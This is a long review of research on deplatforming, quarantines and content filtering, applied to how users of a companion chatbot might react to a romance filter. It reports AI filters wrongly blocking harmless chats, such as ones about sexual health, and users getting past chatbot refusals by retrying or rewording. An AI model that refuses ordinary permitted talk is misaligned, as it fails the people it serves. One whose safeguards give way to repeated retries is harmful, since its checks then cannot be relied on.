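When a platform removes a prominent person, that person loses an audience, but the audience members keep their accounts and lose only that person's posts. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) compares two groups of verified users on Gettr, a Twitter-like site popular with the far right. Of the 454 whom Twitter had banned, 53% were active on Gettr on an average day. Of the 1,588 who still had Twitter accounts, 10% were active on Gettr and 69% on Twitter. The two groups posted similar material to the same audience, so access to Twitter is the most likely reason for the gap. The study includes only people who joined Gettr, so it does not show how many banned people move.

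A filtered chatbot's users resemble the people who still had Twitter accounts, since they can try a rival and return.

The main evidence about audiences comes from *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter* (Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues, 2021), which studied Twitter's bans of Alex Jones, Milo Yiannopoulos and Owen Benjamin, three far-right figures with large followings. Tweets about them fell by an average of 92% after the bans. Some of that drop came from opponents, who had been calling for the bans and tweeted less about the three men afterward. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and Cluet i Martinell (2024) likewise found that permanent and temporary removals reduce online attention to influencers.

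The supporters' own tweeting changed much less. Jhaver and colleagues compared the tweets of 9,066 supporters in the six months before and the six months after the bans. The median change was a drop of about 9% among Jones's supporters, 10% among Yiannopoulos's and 19% among Benjamin's. Of the supporters, 43% tweeted significantly less and 31% significantly more. Treating the 92% fall in discussion as a fall in use would therefore exaggerate the loss of activity several times over.

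After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter removed 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) studied the effects in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, using a panel of more than 500,000 users. Followers of the removed accounts shared less misinformation afterward, and many other people who had spread it left Twitter without being banned. The attack also changed what people were posting, so the researchers could not say how much of the decline in misinformation the removals had caused.

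An audience may also turn to similar commentators on the same platform. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that, after Twitter's removals, tweets from the remaining right-wing commentators became 88% more viral. The removals may not have caused the increase.

When a whole service closes, its users cannot stay. Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the far right, on 11 January 2021, and Parler was offline until 25 February. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) compared 344 people who had used Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had used other fringe sites instead. All of them belonged to panels whose members had agreed to let the research company Nielsen track their devices.

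On desktop computers, Parler's shutdown lowered the chance that a Parler user visited the site on a given day by 7.4 percentage points and raised the chance of a visit to another fringe site by 10.9 points. On phones, the chance of visiting Parler fell by 17.6 points and the chance of visiting another fringe site rose by 15.9. Overall use of fringe sites did not change significantly, though the sample had so few Parler users that a modest fall could have gone undetected. This is the clearest evidence of near-complete substitution, but it comes from a period of exceptional political unrest, when interest in these sites was unusually high.

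### What successful moves required

The communities that re-formed elsewhere already had sites to move to. Moderators of r/The_Donald built thedonald.win in 2019, after the quarantine and months before Reddit stopped most members from posting. Parler's users could turn to Gab, Rumble and Telegram, which were already running.

Users of banned communities needed enough people to move at once, because a forum with few members has little to read. Such a move can reverse quickly. When the podcaster Joe Rogan joined Gettr in January 2022, many of his supporters followed, but he quit ten days later. According to Mekacher and colleagues, half of the ordinary users who registered that month were inactive within 68 days, compared with 216 days for those who registered in July 2021. A person who switches companion apps does not need others to move too, because the new chatbot will reply regardless.

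Organisers helped users move together. The moderators of r/The_Donald advertised the new site in posts pinned to the top of the subreddit. A leading member of r/Incels had discussed a move with its moderators before the ban, then set up incels.co, and members used the chat service Discord to coordinate their arrival. Parler's users found other sites, though the study of Parler describes no comparable campaign, so organisers may matter less when good substitutes already exist.

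Researchers have mostly studied communities that re-formed, so it is hard to tell which of these conditions were essential. A fair test would compare these communities with ones that tried to move and failed, but nobody has done that yet.

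## What quarantines, post removals and hidden content do to activity

Platforms also use measures milder than a ban, which let users stay and change only what they can find, say or see. These measures look more like an output filter than a ban does, each in a different way.

| Measure | What an existing user loses | Does the user find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Easy access to a community, and its supply of newcomers | Yes, from a warning page |
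| Removal of a post | Something the user wrote | Often, sometimes with a reason |
| Hidden content | Some of what other people wrote | Usually not |
| Ban on a category of content | Everything of one kind | Yes |
| Output filter on a chatbot | Some of the chatbot's replies | Only if the replacement is noticeable |

### Quarantines and the supply of newcomers

A quarantined community keeps running, so researchers can compare activity inside it before and after the quarantine. Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for two subreddits in *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit*. Reddit quarantined r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist forum with more than 250,000 subscribers, in September 2018, and r/The_Donald, which had more than 750,000, nine months later.

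The researchers counted posts and comments in ten-day periods, from 180 days before each quarantine to 180 days after. They also counted newcomers, people who had not posted there earlier in the data. They fitted a trend to each series and measured how far the trend jumped at the quarantine. They repeated the analysis on 100 related subreddits for each community to check that Reddit as a whole had not changed.

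| Change at the quarantine | r/TheRedPill | r/The_Donald |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | −79.5% | −58.2% |
| All posts and comments | −52.4% | +3.7% |

The small rise at r/The_Donald was not unusual among the related subreddits. The other three changes were large, and the drops in newcomers were extreme compared with those elsewhere.

The paper treats the change in posts as a change in existing members' behavior, but the count includes everyone's posts, so some of the 52% fall at r/TheRedPill must be posts that the missing newcomers would have written. The paper does not report how many existing members left either community.

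A measure that only stops people from joining can look like one that drives people out. In a hypothetical community of 1,000 active members, a fifth leave each month and 200 newcomers replace them. If a quarantine cuts newcomers by 80%, to 40 a month, but doesn't make existing members any more likely to leave, the community shrinks to 840 members after one month and about 410 after six. That 59% drop over six months comes entirely from fewer people joining.

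Following the original 1,000 people avoids this mistake. After six months, 262 of them are still active, the same number as there would have been without the quarantine. A companion app could make the same mistake if news of a filter discouraged sign-ups, because its monthly count of active users would drop while retention among existing users stayed the same.

The related subreddits also lost posts, by an average of about 41% in one set of 100 and 20% in the other. Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest that the quarantines depressed activity in neighbouring communities. But if a wider decline was already under way, the quarantine did not cause all of r/TheRedPill's 52% fall.

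### What regular members did after the quarantine

Trujillo and Cresci (2022), in *Make Reddit Great Again*, removed the effect of newcomers by following only the 2,239 people who had posted in r/The_Donald at least once in each of the 30 weeks before the quarantine. These core users were about 1% of everyone who posted there, but they wrote more than half of the comments. The researchers used a statistical model to project each time series forward as if the quarantine had not happened, and compared the projections with the actual data for the next 30 weeks.

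| Daily average after the quarantine | Projected | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People commenting in r/The_Donald | 7,492 | 5,967 | −20.4% |
| Comments in r/The_Donald | 28,501 | 25,457 | −10.7% |
| Core users commenting there | 1,529 | 1,176 | −23% |
| Core users' comments there | 8,940 | 6,529 | −27% |
| Core users commenting elsewhere on Reddit | 932 | 797 | −14.5% |
| Core users' comments elsewhere on Reddit | 5,780 | 4,748 | −17.9% |

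Trujillo and Cresci found a fall in total comments and Chandrasekharan and colleagues found a slight rise for the same quarantine because they measured different periods. Chandrasekharan and colleagues estimated the immediate change, when members were busy discussing the quarantine. Trujillo and Cresci averaged over 30 weeks, and in their data a burst of activity lasted about two days before a decline began. An app that judged a filter by its first weekend could also miss a later decline, because users who are angry about the filter are still active.

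On an average day, 53% of the core users commented in the subreddit, compared with a projected 68%. This 23% fall would result if nearly a quarter of them had quit, or if nobody had quit but the typical member had gone from commenting almost five days a week to fewer than four. The difference would matter to an app's managers because a monthly retention figure would fall only in the first case.

The way the researchers chose core users also exaggerates the effect. They excluded anyone who missed a single week before the quarantine, so nobody in the group left during that period. Afterwards, some were bound to leave for ordinary reasons, but the model based its projection on the period without departures. A group of equally regular posters from another subreddit would have shown how many departures to expect without a quarantine, but Trujillo and Cresci judged that no independent community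 was similar enough to serve as a control.

After the quarantine, the core users also commented less in other subreddits, but they submitted about as many new posts there as projected. After Reddit stopped most members from submitting posts to r/The_Donald in February 2020, their submissions elsewhere fell by 33% and the number of them submitting on a given day fell by 25%. Part of that drop reflects the move to thedonald.win. Comments elsewhere fell by 7%, less than after the quarantine, and that estimate is compatible with no change.

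A modest average fall in activity may combine users who stop completely with others who write more than before. In *One of Many*, Trujillo and Cresci (2023) examined the measures against r/The_Donald user by user and found that measures with strong effects on the community coincided with extreme and varied reactions among individuals. A forecast for a chatbot therefore needs the distribution of users' responses as well as the average, especially if a small number of heavy users pay for most subscriptions.

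Judging by these two communities, a quarantine is a poor model for a filter because its clearest effect is on newcomers, while a filter changes existing users' conversations.

### Removed posts and the people who wrote them

Removing a single post is closer to a filter interrupting a conversation. In both cases, the platform stops something the person tried to do and may or may not explain why.

In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed Reddit users whose posts moderators had removed. Of these users, 37% did not understand why their posts were removed, and 29% expressed some frustration. Those who had read the community's guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to be willing to post again.

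That evidence is about attitudes, and people who already felt at home in a community may have been more likely to read its guidelines. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts to link removal explanations to users' later behaviour. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) summarises that paper as finding that users who receive explanations tend to post more acceptably in that community afterwards.

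A later study, described by UF Warrington College of Business, found a similar pattern among about 10,000 Reddit users and more than 99,000 posts across 40 subreddits. Removals were associated with fewer later violations and better-received posts, and the association was stronger when users got an explanation. In studies like this, fewer violations don't necessarily mean that users stayed, because someone who quits in annoyance also stops breaking rules.

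Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019), in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, came closest to separating the effect of a removal from the circumstances that led to it. They studied r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Its moderators removed 22,788 comments between January 2015 and March 2018, usually with a public reply that explained the reason and how to appeal.

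Members who had comments removed by moderators left the subreddit at somewhat higher rates than other members, even after the researchers adjusted for how active they had been. The removals could have driven them away, or people who had just lost their temper in an argument could have been about to leave anyway.

To deal with that problem, the researchers used delays in moderation. In about 40% of cases, moderators took more than two hours to remove a comment, and some users kept commenting in the meantime. The researchers compared each user's last comment before the removal with their first one after it. They then subtracted the change in a matched user who had also broken a rule but had not yet been told, because moderators removed that user's comment slightly later.

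Removal made the author's next comment less likely to break a rule. It showed no sign of changing how soon people commented again, how much they wrote or how deep into a discussion they went. That is mildly reassuring for an operator whose chatbot occasionally refuses a request. But everyone in the comparison had commented again within a week of the removal, so the design could not detect people who left because of it, and the higher departure rate remains unexplained.

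Removals also differ from a chatbot filter in what the user loses and how often, which affects how well the findings transfer. A Reddit user whose comment is removed loses one contribution to a public argument and can still read everyone else's. Moderators removed about one comment in 180 on r/ChangeMyView during the period the data covers. A companion chatbot's filter takes away the reply the user came for, and may do so many times in one evening.

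### An experiment that hid toxic posts

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues changed what people received instead of what they could write. In July 2022 they recruited people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. When recruiting, they said that the extension might change the content of pages, but did not mention toxicity.

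The main sample had 742 people. For the first two weeks, the extension only collected data. For the next six weeks, it hid toxic posts, comments and replies from 391 randomly chosen participants and hid nothing from the other 351. It scored each piece of text with Detoxify, rating software that Cima and colleagues later used on Reddit comments, and hid anything that scored above 0.3. A score of 0.3 means roughly that three in ten human raters would call the text toxic.

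The extension hid 6.6% of the content the platforms served to the treated group, and the average toxicity of what the group saw fell by 73%. It hid most items in a fraction of a second, and the next post moved up to fill the gap, so a casual user would probably not have noticed.

This is the nearest thing in research on online communities to filtering a chatbot's output, for several reasons:

- A separate check scored each item after the platform had produced it and before the user was likely to see it, just as an output filter does. The platforms' own recommendation systems did not change.
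- Nobody lost an account, a community or the ability to post, and nobody was punished.
- The researchers assigned the filter at random, an advantage that no study of a ban or quarantine has.

Participants spent less time on the filtered sites. Daily time fell by 1.3 minutes on Facebook (9.2% of the average) and by 0.6 minutes on YouTube (6.8%). The estimated fall on Twitter, 0.4 minutes, was too small to distinguish from no change. Participants also saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook, not counting the few that the extension hid. The reduction in overall engagement was stable across the six weeks.

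Most of the lost time seems to have gone to competitors. Treated participants spent about two minutes a day less on the three filtered platforms combined. They spent 1.8 minutes a day more, an increase of 22%, on 38 related sites that the researchers had listed in advance, including Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. A retention figure would not have shown this shift. The estimate of 1.8 minutes is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 3.4, but it is the only randomised evidence in this group of studies that filtering moves people's activity to unfiltered services.

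The effect on engagement was stronger among people whose feeds were more toxic than the median before the filter began. This supports counting exposed users separately. It also suggests, but does not prove, that people who tolerate or enjoy a kind of content disengage more when it is removed.

These effects are modest, and the sample was fairly small. When the researchers calculated the margin of error more cautiously, the fall in engagement across all three platforms was significant only at the 10% level, although the fall on Facebook was still significant at the usual 5% level. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, where participants did a little over half of their Facebook and Twitter browsing.

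The experiment did not measure how many people gave up a platform. During its six weeks, 9% of the treated group and 12.5% of the control group dropped out of the study, a difference that chance could explain. Hiding content evidently did not make people uninstall the extension, but participants had no reason to blame it for anything.

### Less use, but not necessarily worse off

Using a site less after filtering doesn't necessarily mean that people like it less. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, a survey of 4,120 people who saw posts of varying toxicity. Those shown more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points (18%) more likely to open the comments, though they earned nothing extra by doing so.

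The researchers then asked how much people would want to be paid to read more posts like these, since someone who finds the material unpleasant should ask for more. They found weak evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a comparable neutral one, and no meaningful difference for a post that was only profane. Participants rated the hateful post less entertaining than its neutral counterpart, and the profane post more entertaining.

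So only some of the material that holds people's attention also pleases them. The browser experiment's closing survey found no significant change in well-being or in what people would pay to keep the extension, but only about half the participants answered it, so it had little power to detect one. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised their abstract in May 2026, keeping the findings on engagement, curiosity and switching to other platforms but removing any mention of welfare.

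So if people spent less time on a companion app after a filter was added, that would not show that they had been better off before. The drop would still reduce advertising income, and it might or might not come before cancellations.

### Larger trials that found no change

Two much bigger randomised trials, each with 100,000 users, found no effect on use. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports both trials, which took place on Nextdoor, a social network where neighbours use their real names.

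The first trial, in 2022, hid comments that a member had reported and that Nextdoor's software judged likely to break the rules. Most people had already seen a comment by the time someone reported it, so views of offensive comments fell by only 12%. The second, which began in November 2023, scored posts and comments as soon as people wrote them and cut views of offensive posts by 95%. The filter did not significantly change how often people visited or how much they read or wrote in either trial.

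The published figures are precise enough to rule out a large average effect. In the second trial, they imply a 95% interval for the change in visits from a 2.6% fall to a 1.1% rise. This appears to contradict the browser experiment.

The amount of hidden material probably accounts for much of the difference. In the control group of the second Nextdoor trial, about one viewed post in 1,700 and one comment in 400 were offensive. A filter that hides nearly all of the offensive posts and 70% of the offensive comments therefore hides roughly one item in 1,000, while the browser extension hid 66 in 1,000. The extension also used a much stricter threshold, 0.3 compared with 0.7, although the two scores came from different software.

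When exposure is that rare, an average over all users is little help in understanding the few who cared. If 1% of users had come for the hidden material and a fifth of them left, average visits would fall by about 0.2%, far too little for even this trial to detect. Grüning and Katsaros also looked separately at people who had seen offensive comments before the trial and found no drop in their use, but most of those people would still have seen very few such comments.

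A company could correctly cite the Nextdoor result to argue that filtering rare, unsought content doesn't harm business. But a filter on romance might block a large share of the replies to someone who opens a companion app for a romantic conversation, and none of these experiments tested a share anywhere near that size.

Both experiments also hid content silently. Grüning and Katsaros point to an earlier study of Facebook comments by Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023). Commenters became less likely to post something similar after Facebook removed a comment and told them, but filtering a comment from view had no measurable effect. Grüning and Katsaros think the notice explains the difference, because people cannot respond to what they do not know about. This is plausible but untested, because the comments that prompted a notice were also removed.

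If they are right, the silent experiments underestimate the effect of any chatbot filter that users can see. A refusal in the middle of a scene makes the filter obvious even without a separate notice. When a post is hidden from a feed, another takes its place, but a chatbot user has asked for something specific and can tell that it hasn't arrived.

### What fills the gap

The content a platform shows as a replacement may affect activity more than the removal itself. In an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian app similar to TikTok, Kalra (2025) replaced the personalised feed with randomly chosen posts. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, and overall use fell by 35%.

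That is by far the largest loss of activity in this group of experiments, but toxicity was only a small part of what changed. Users also lost everything the app had learned about their tastes, from sport to music, so the 35% cannot be taken as the effect of seeing fewer toxic posts. A gentler redesign seems to put users off much less. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a study on the social network Bluesky, in which alternatives to an engagement-based feed reduced exposure to toxic content while people still enjoyed the platform. Enjoyment is not the same as continued use, as the survey on toxic posts showed.

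These studies differ from the browser experiment much as safety tuning differs from an output filter. If tuning makes a character duller in all its conversations, Kalra's random feed may be the better warning, although no one has tested that comparison.

### Tumblr's ban on adult content

On 17 December 2018, the blogging site Tumblr banned most sexually explicit images and video. Unlike these experiments, the ban took away a whole kind of material that people had come for. Users kept their accounts and could still post everything else. Tumblr's ban removed something closer to the romantic and sexual replies the app plans to block than any subreddit ban did.

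The best-known figures come from SimilarWeb, which estimates web traffic, and appeared in The Verge in March 2019. Visits fell 29%, from 521 million in December to 370 million in February. Because February is three days shorter, the drop in visits per day was smaller, about 21%.

Even the lower figure is a raw change in visits, with no control group, and it does not measure how many people left. Someone who used to come every day and now comes twice a week lowers the count without leaving. The December baseline is also unreliable, because it covers the two weeks before the ban and the two weeks after, and the announcement probably brought people back to save their blogs or complain.

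Other things changed at the same time. Apple had removed Tumblr's app from its App Store in November, after child sexual abuse images got past the site's checks, and restored it in mid-December. Some people may have used the website more while they could not download the app, which would have raised the starting figure. Tumblr's software then flagged many harmless pictures as explicit, so people who had never posted adult material also had a reason to be angry.

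Tumblr users also depended on one another. When an artist stopped posting, followers with no interest in explicit images lost that artist's other work, and some may have left as a result. The fall in traffic would include them as well as people who left because of the rule itself.

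## Which causes of leaving exist in one-to-one chat

Artists who quit Tumblr may have taken followers with them, but a private chat with a companion character has no artists to follow elsewhere. Other causes of leaving, such as a rival with looser rules, could operate in both places. A figure from Reddit or Tumblr helps forecast whether users will leave a filtered chatbot only to the extent that the same causes are at work.

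### Comparing the two cases

Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, give social scientists a method for judging whether one study's result will hold elsewhere. They distinguish differences in the people, the intervention, the outcome and the setting. All four differ between a subreddit ban and a filtered companion app.

| | Studies of subreddit bans | Companion app with a filter |
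|---|---|---|
| People | Active members of communities that Reddit closed, often for hate or harassment | Anyone whose conversations the filter changes |
| Measure | Closing a meeting place | Blocking some of a chatbot's replies |
| Outcome | No more posts or comments | No more sessions, or a cancelled subscription |
| Setting | People talking to people, on a site with many other communities | One person and a machine |

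A difference between the study's users and the app's users is often the easiest kind to correct. If young users react more strongly and the app has more of them, an analyst can give the young people in the original study more weight. But this works only if the study recorded age, and Reddit's public data include a username, a time, a community and some text, but no age field.

Companion users are also a varied group. *Chatbots as Social Companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023) surveyed 82 regular users of Replika, 69.5% of them men. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 13 people, 11 of them women, whose companions were mostly on general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

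Analysts also cannot adjust for anything that did not vary within the original studies. Some banned communities had close substitutes on Reddit and others did not, so the studies provide some evidence about the effect of substitutes. None of the communities' members was talking to a machine, so reweighting Reddit data cannot show what difference that makes. Egami and Hartman consider differences in the measure and the outcome even harder to correct after a study ends.

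They also distinguish predicting an effect's size from predicting only its direction. Predicting direction requires a weaker assumption, that the new effect lies within the range of effects already measured. If several varied interventions all drove people away, and the new one's effect falls within their range, it should drive people away too.

### Ten causes of leaving or staying

| Cause | After a subreddit ban | In filtered companion chat |
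|---|---|---|
| Loss of an audience and replies | Present | Audience absent; replies still come, but may not be the ones wanted |
| Friends leaving together | Present | Mostly absent |
| Few alternatives on the same platform | Depends on the community | Present if the filter covers every character |
| Resentment at being punished | Present | Present, although nobody has been accused |
| Stigma | Present | Present, but it could push either way |
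| Attachment to one counterpart | Usually weak | Strong; it can hold users or drive them out |
| Payment and stored history | Mostly absent | Present, mainly as reasons to stay |
| Ease of switching | Low if others must move too | High |
| False blocks | Absent | Present |
| Relief from unwanted replies | Absent for members | Reversed: a reason to stay |

The entries are judgements based on uneven evidence. Much of what researchers know about companion users comes from interviews and forum posts, which can show that a cause exists but not how many users leave because of it.

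### Replies, audiences and friends

Joyce and Kraut, cited by Thomas and colleagues, give three reasons people keep posting in a community: they get good reactions, return favours, and form bonds with other members. Banning the community removes all three at once.

Good reactions seem to bring people back. *The Effect of Social Feedback in a Reddit Weight Loss Community* (2016) found that feedback on a first post raised its author's chance of returning by 14% to 24%. The first piece of feedback mattered most, and anything beyond the fourth made little difference. *All Who Wander* (2015) found that the same people's first posts had scored better in communities where they posted again than in those they abandoned after one post.

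Neither finding comes from an experiment, and someone who writes a good first post may be more likely to return anyway. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (Zhou, Chen and Budak, 2026) deals with this problem more carefully. English Wikipedia assigns every new account a volunteer mentor, but about a quarter of newcomers' questions never get a reply. The researchers compared newcomers who got a reply with those who didn't, within groups that were similar on 164 characteristics.

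A reply raised the share of newcomers who edited an article in the next 14 days by an estimated 1.8 percentage points, from about 20% to 22%. The gain was about half as large when the researchers measured both groups from the same moment. If so few newcomers stay because of a human reply, losing replies may be only a modest cause of leaving. Regular members of a banned community have more to lose, however, because they have been getting replies for months.

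Users of a companion chatbot have no audience to lose, and they get answers at once, whereas the typical Wikipedia reply took 5.7 hours. But when a filter blocks a request, the reply no longer fits what the user asked for. Among Wikipedia newcomers who got an answer, those whose answer stayed closer to their question went on to edit more. This is only an association, but it suggests that a quick refusal is a poor substitute for the reply someone wanted.

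Friends leaving together matters much less in a companion app, because users do not need one another to chat. Character.AI is a partial exception, since its users create characters for others, and a creator who leaves stops adding new ones. Even on Reddit, departures do not always spread. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) found that when alternative mobile apps for reading the site shut down, their users became less active but did not set off a cascade of other departures.

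Companion users also meet outside the chat. The subreddit r/MyBoyfriendIsAI has more than 75,000 members, who exchange advice on restoring a companion after an update. Users could hear about a rival chatbot on such a forum, or learn how to stay with the one they have.

### Punishment and stigma

Some users feel punished by a filter, even though nobody has accused them of breaking a rule. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 long-term companion users. One expressed a feeling to an OpenAI chatbot and received a reply in a noticeably different tone, with a badge that signalled a safety intervention. This person felt stigmatised and compared losing control of a paid product to a punishment. Another interviewee preferred the fixed warning banners on Google's Gemini, which did not change the tone of the conversation.

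How a chatbot refuses may therefore matter as much as the rule behind the refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way a chatbot responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in people's judgements about what chatbots ought to do, while the user's intention accounted for 0.04%. The study measured opinions about refusals, so it does not show that a badly worded one makes people leave.

Stigma exists in both settings. Reddit's bans publicly marked some communities as hateful, while companion users face disapproval whether or not anyone filters their chats. One person interviewed by Eom and colleagues received death threats after posting about a companion, and another interviewed by Lee and colleagues told family members that the chatbot was for business. Young users described in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) worried that others would think less of them.

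That disapproval could make users more or less likely to leave over a filter. Five of Lee and colleagues' 13 interviewees valued their companion as a place free of judgement, and a disapproving refusal would spoil that. But people who cannot discuss a companion with friends have fewer alternatives, and Eom and colleagues argue that this isolation makes them rely more on the platform. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

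### Attachment, payment and switching

Few of the relationships between members of banned subreddits reappeared on Voat. A companion user, by contrast, may have spent months with a single character; the relationships in Lee and colleagues' interviews had lasted 9.9 months on average. Participants said that safety restrictions changed how their companions talked, and one likened the result to a lobotomy. But these disruptions rarely ended the relationship. People wrote new instructions, agreed on code words and kept documents to help restore the character they knew.

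Lee and colleagues recruited mainly from forums for people with AI companions. Someone who gave up a companion because of the restrictions would probably have left the forum too, so this finding is very weak evidence that attached users will put up with a filter.

Zhang and colleagues followed Character.AI users for about a year. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to be using them at the end, and the odds nearly doubled with each unit on the study's intensity scale. Naming companionship as the main purpose made no detectable difference. Habit may therefore keep people using chatbots more reliably than the wish for a companion does, at least in ordinary conditions. The researchers had no record of Character.AI's moderation changes, so they could not test how intensive users or companionship seekers respond to a filter.

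Payment and stored history mostly give users reasons to stay. Neither gives members of a banned Reddit community much reason to remain, because Reddit is free and a ban deletes the community's past posts. A filtered chatbot usually keeps the user's conversations, and some companion apps charge for better memory. Eom and colleagues conclude that continuity is what these companies sell. Someone who has paid for a year may also wait until the subscription ends to leave, and a 30-day retention figure would then miss the loss. But payment raises expectations too, and the user who felt punished also complained of not getting what they paid for.

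A stored history does less to keep users on a platform when they can copy it. Several participants in Lee and colleagues' study moved their companions to other chatbots, a practice called porting, and treated a companion as a set of traits that could run on any model. In Eom and colleagues' interviews, people who were less attached to one platform saw switching as a possible response to harm, especially if they could take their history with them. Two interviewees already ran models on their own computers, where no company can add a filter.

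Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that Reddit's rivals struggled to match its range of communities. A rival chatbot doesn't need a range of communities, but users may dislike its personality. Lee and colleagues' participants praised xAI's Grok for its relative lack of restrictions, but often disliked its manner. They found Anthropic's Claude kind but less spontaneous than the OpenAI model they had been using.

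### False blocks and relief

A filter checks one reply at a time and can mistakenly interrupt a harmless conversation, whereas closing a subreddit does not interrupt conversations in other subreddits. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) describes SHIELD, a system that looks for unhealthy emotional patterns in companion conversations and intervenes. Of its interventions, 63.3% were correct and the rest were false alarms.

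How often an innocent user would notice depends on how much harmless content the system disturbs, which that figure does not measure. With a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, SHIELD preserved 93.1% of appropriate content. If that rate applied to single replies, a person who received 50 harmless replies in an evening would see three or four wrong interventions, though a filter for romance might do better or worse.

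One of Eom and colleagues' interviewees had run into filters during harmless conversations about female sexual health. Such mistakes expose people to the filter even if they never wanted the forbidden material, so the app's managers would undercount exposed users if they included only people with romantic chats.

A filter can also remove content that drives users away. Another interviewee used a chatbot to work through emotions until the character developed a sexual fetish. The user tried to fix this with help from customer support and tips from other users, then deleted the companion after two or three weeks. A working filter might have prevented that. *No Love Among Haters* (2023) notes that people leaving online health forums also often cite unpleasant contact, in their case other users' negative emotions.

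*Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with chatbots, found many complaints about unwanted or exaggerated sexual advances, as well as complaints about too little sexual interest. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), which examined posts about Character.AI, complaints of too little sexual content were far more common. This suggests that a stricter filter would annoy more people than it relieved.

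However, the count probably understates relief. Character.AI already restricted sexual content, so its users had less of it to object to. People who quit over unwanted advances are also unlikely to keep posting about the app.

### A ban reaches few users, but a filter can reach them all

The eight banned communities that Thomas and colleagues studied had 45,603 active members in total, counting anyone active in two communities twice. If the bans had made 10% of them stop posting, Reddit would have lost about 4,560 active members over more than three years. r/DarkNetMarkets, which had the most subscribers of the eight, had 175,760 when Reddit closed it, while the popular forum r/StarWars had 731,707 at the end of 2017. These studies therefore cannot show what happens when a measure affects most of a platform's users.

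A weak effect on many users can drive away as many people as a strong effect on a few. Suppose 2,000 of the app's 10,000 users are exposed to a romance filter, and it causes net attrition of 10 percentage points among them, or 200 people. Now suppose the company instead uses safety tuning that makes every character slightly duller. This exposes all 10,000 users, so the app also loses 200 people if net attrition is only 2 points. A manager who looked only at the romance users would miss most of that loss.

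How much of a platform a measure affects also influences what happens to the users who stay. After Reddit bans a community, users elsewhere on the site keep writing posts that give its former members a reason to return. If a filter makes every character in a companion app worse, users have no unaffected part of the app to return to.

### A filter changes the counterpart

A ban closes the place where members met without changing the members, while an output filter leaves the chat open but changes how the chatbot behaves. The Reddit studies include no close equivalent to that change in behavior. Even the browser experiment hid toxic posts by many different people, and participants could not easily tell that anything was missing.

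Users explain the change in two ways. Participants in Lee and colleagues' study generally saw it as something the company had done to their companion, and some described the companion as silenced. *Technically Love* found users who described a filtered character's restraint as a change in its personality rather than in policy. Guingrich and Graziano report the same reaction to Replika's removal of erotic content in 2023, which some users compared to a breakup.

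A user's explanation could affect where they go. Someone who blames the company still wants the character and has a reason to recreate it on a rival app. Someone who thinks the character has changed may see nothing worth recreating and give up companion chat altogether. Both would count as attrition, but only the first would be migration. No study has counted how many users do each.

Small details of style can be part of a character's identity. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* concludes that a new model can make a companion seem like someone else even when the account and history are intact. Users in the study wanted back the character's familiar wording, emojis and excited punctuation. An output filter that blocks an occasional reply doesn't change those details in other replies, while safety tuning may alter them in every message. The two methods could therefore lead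 different numbers of users to leave, even if they suppress the same content, though nobody has tested this.

Users can also work around a filter in ways that a banned community's members cannot. One of Eom and colleagues' interviewees described pressing retry after each refusal until the chatbot complied on the fifth attempt. Some participants in Lee and colleagues' study changed their wording to avoid refusals. Some users may stay only because they can get around the filter, so its retention figures would overestimate retention under a stricter one.

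Dissatisfaction may also build slowly. Lee and colleagues analysed 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI around August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5. The tone had been growing more positive before the switch, changed only slightly when it happened, and then grew steadily more negative. However, the new model differed in much more than its restrictions, and a forum's tone doesn't measure how many users stay.

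### What is left for the user

Many members of banned subreddits stay on Reddit, seemingly because they can still use the rest of the site. Members of r/GunsForSale had other gun forums and did not leave in unusual numbers. But the 288 core users who had commented only in the communities closed in 2020 apparently all stopped commenting.

According to Monti and colleagues, former r/fatpeoplehate members who moved to Voat also joined general communities about gaming and technology, while QAnon followers tended to choose other conspiracy forums. The QAnon followers had left Reddit at about twice the rate of the r/fatpeoplehate members. People who used Reddit for several interests may have had more reason to stay, although the two groups differed in other ways.

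In a dedicated companion app, one filter usually covers every character, so switching characters does not bring back what the filter removed. A user who came only for romance may be in the same position as those 288 people. The comparison is imperfect because a ban removes the whole community, while a filter still lets the character talk about other things, such as the user's day.

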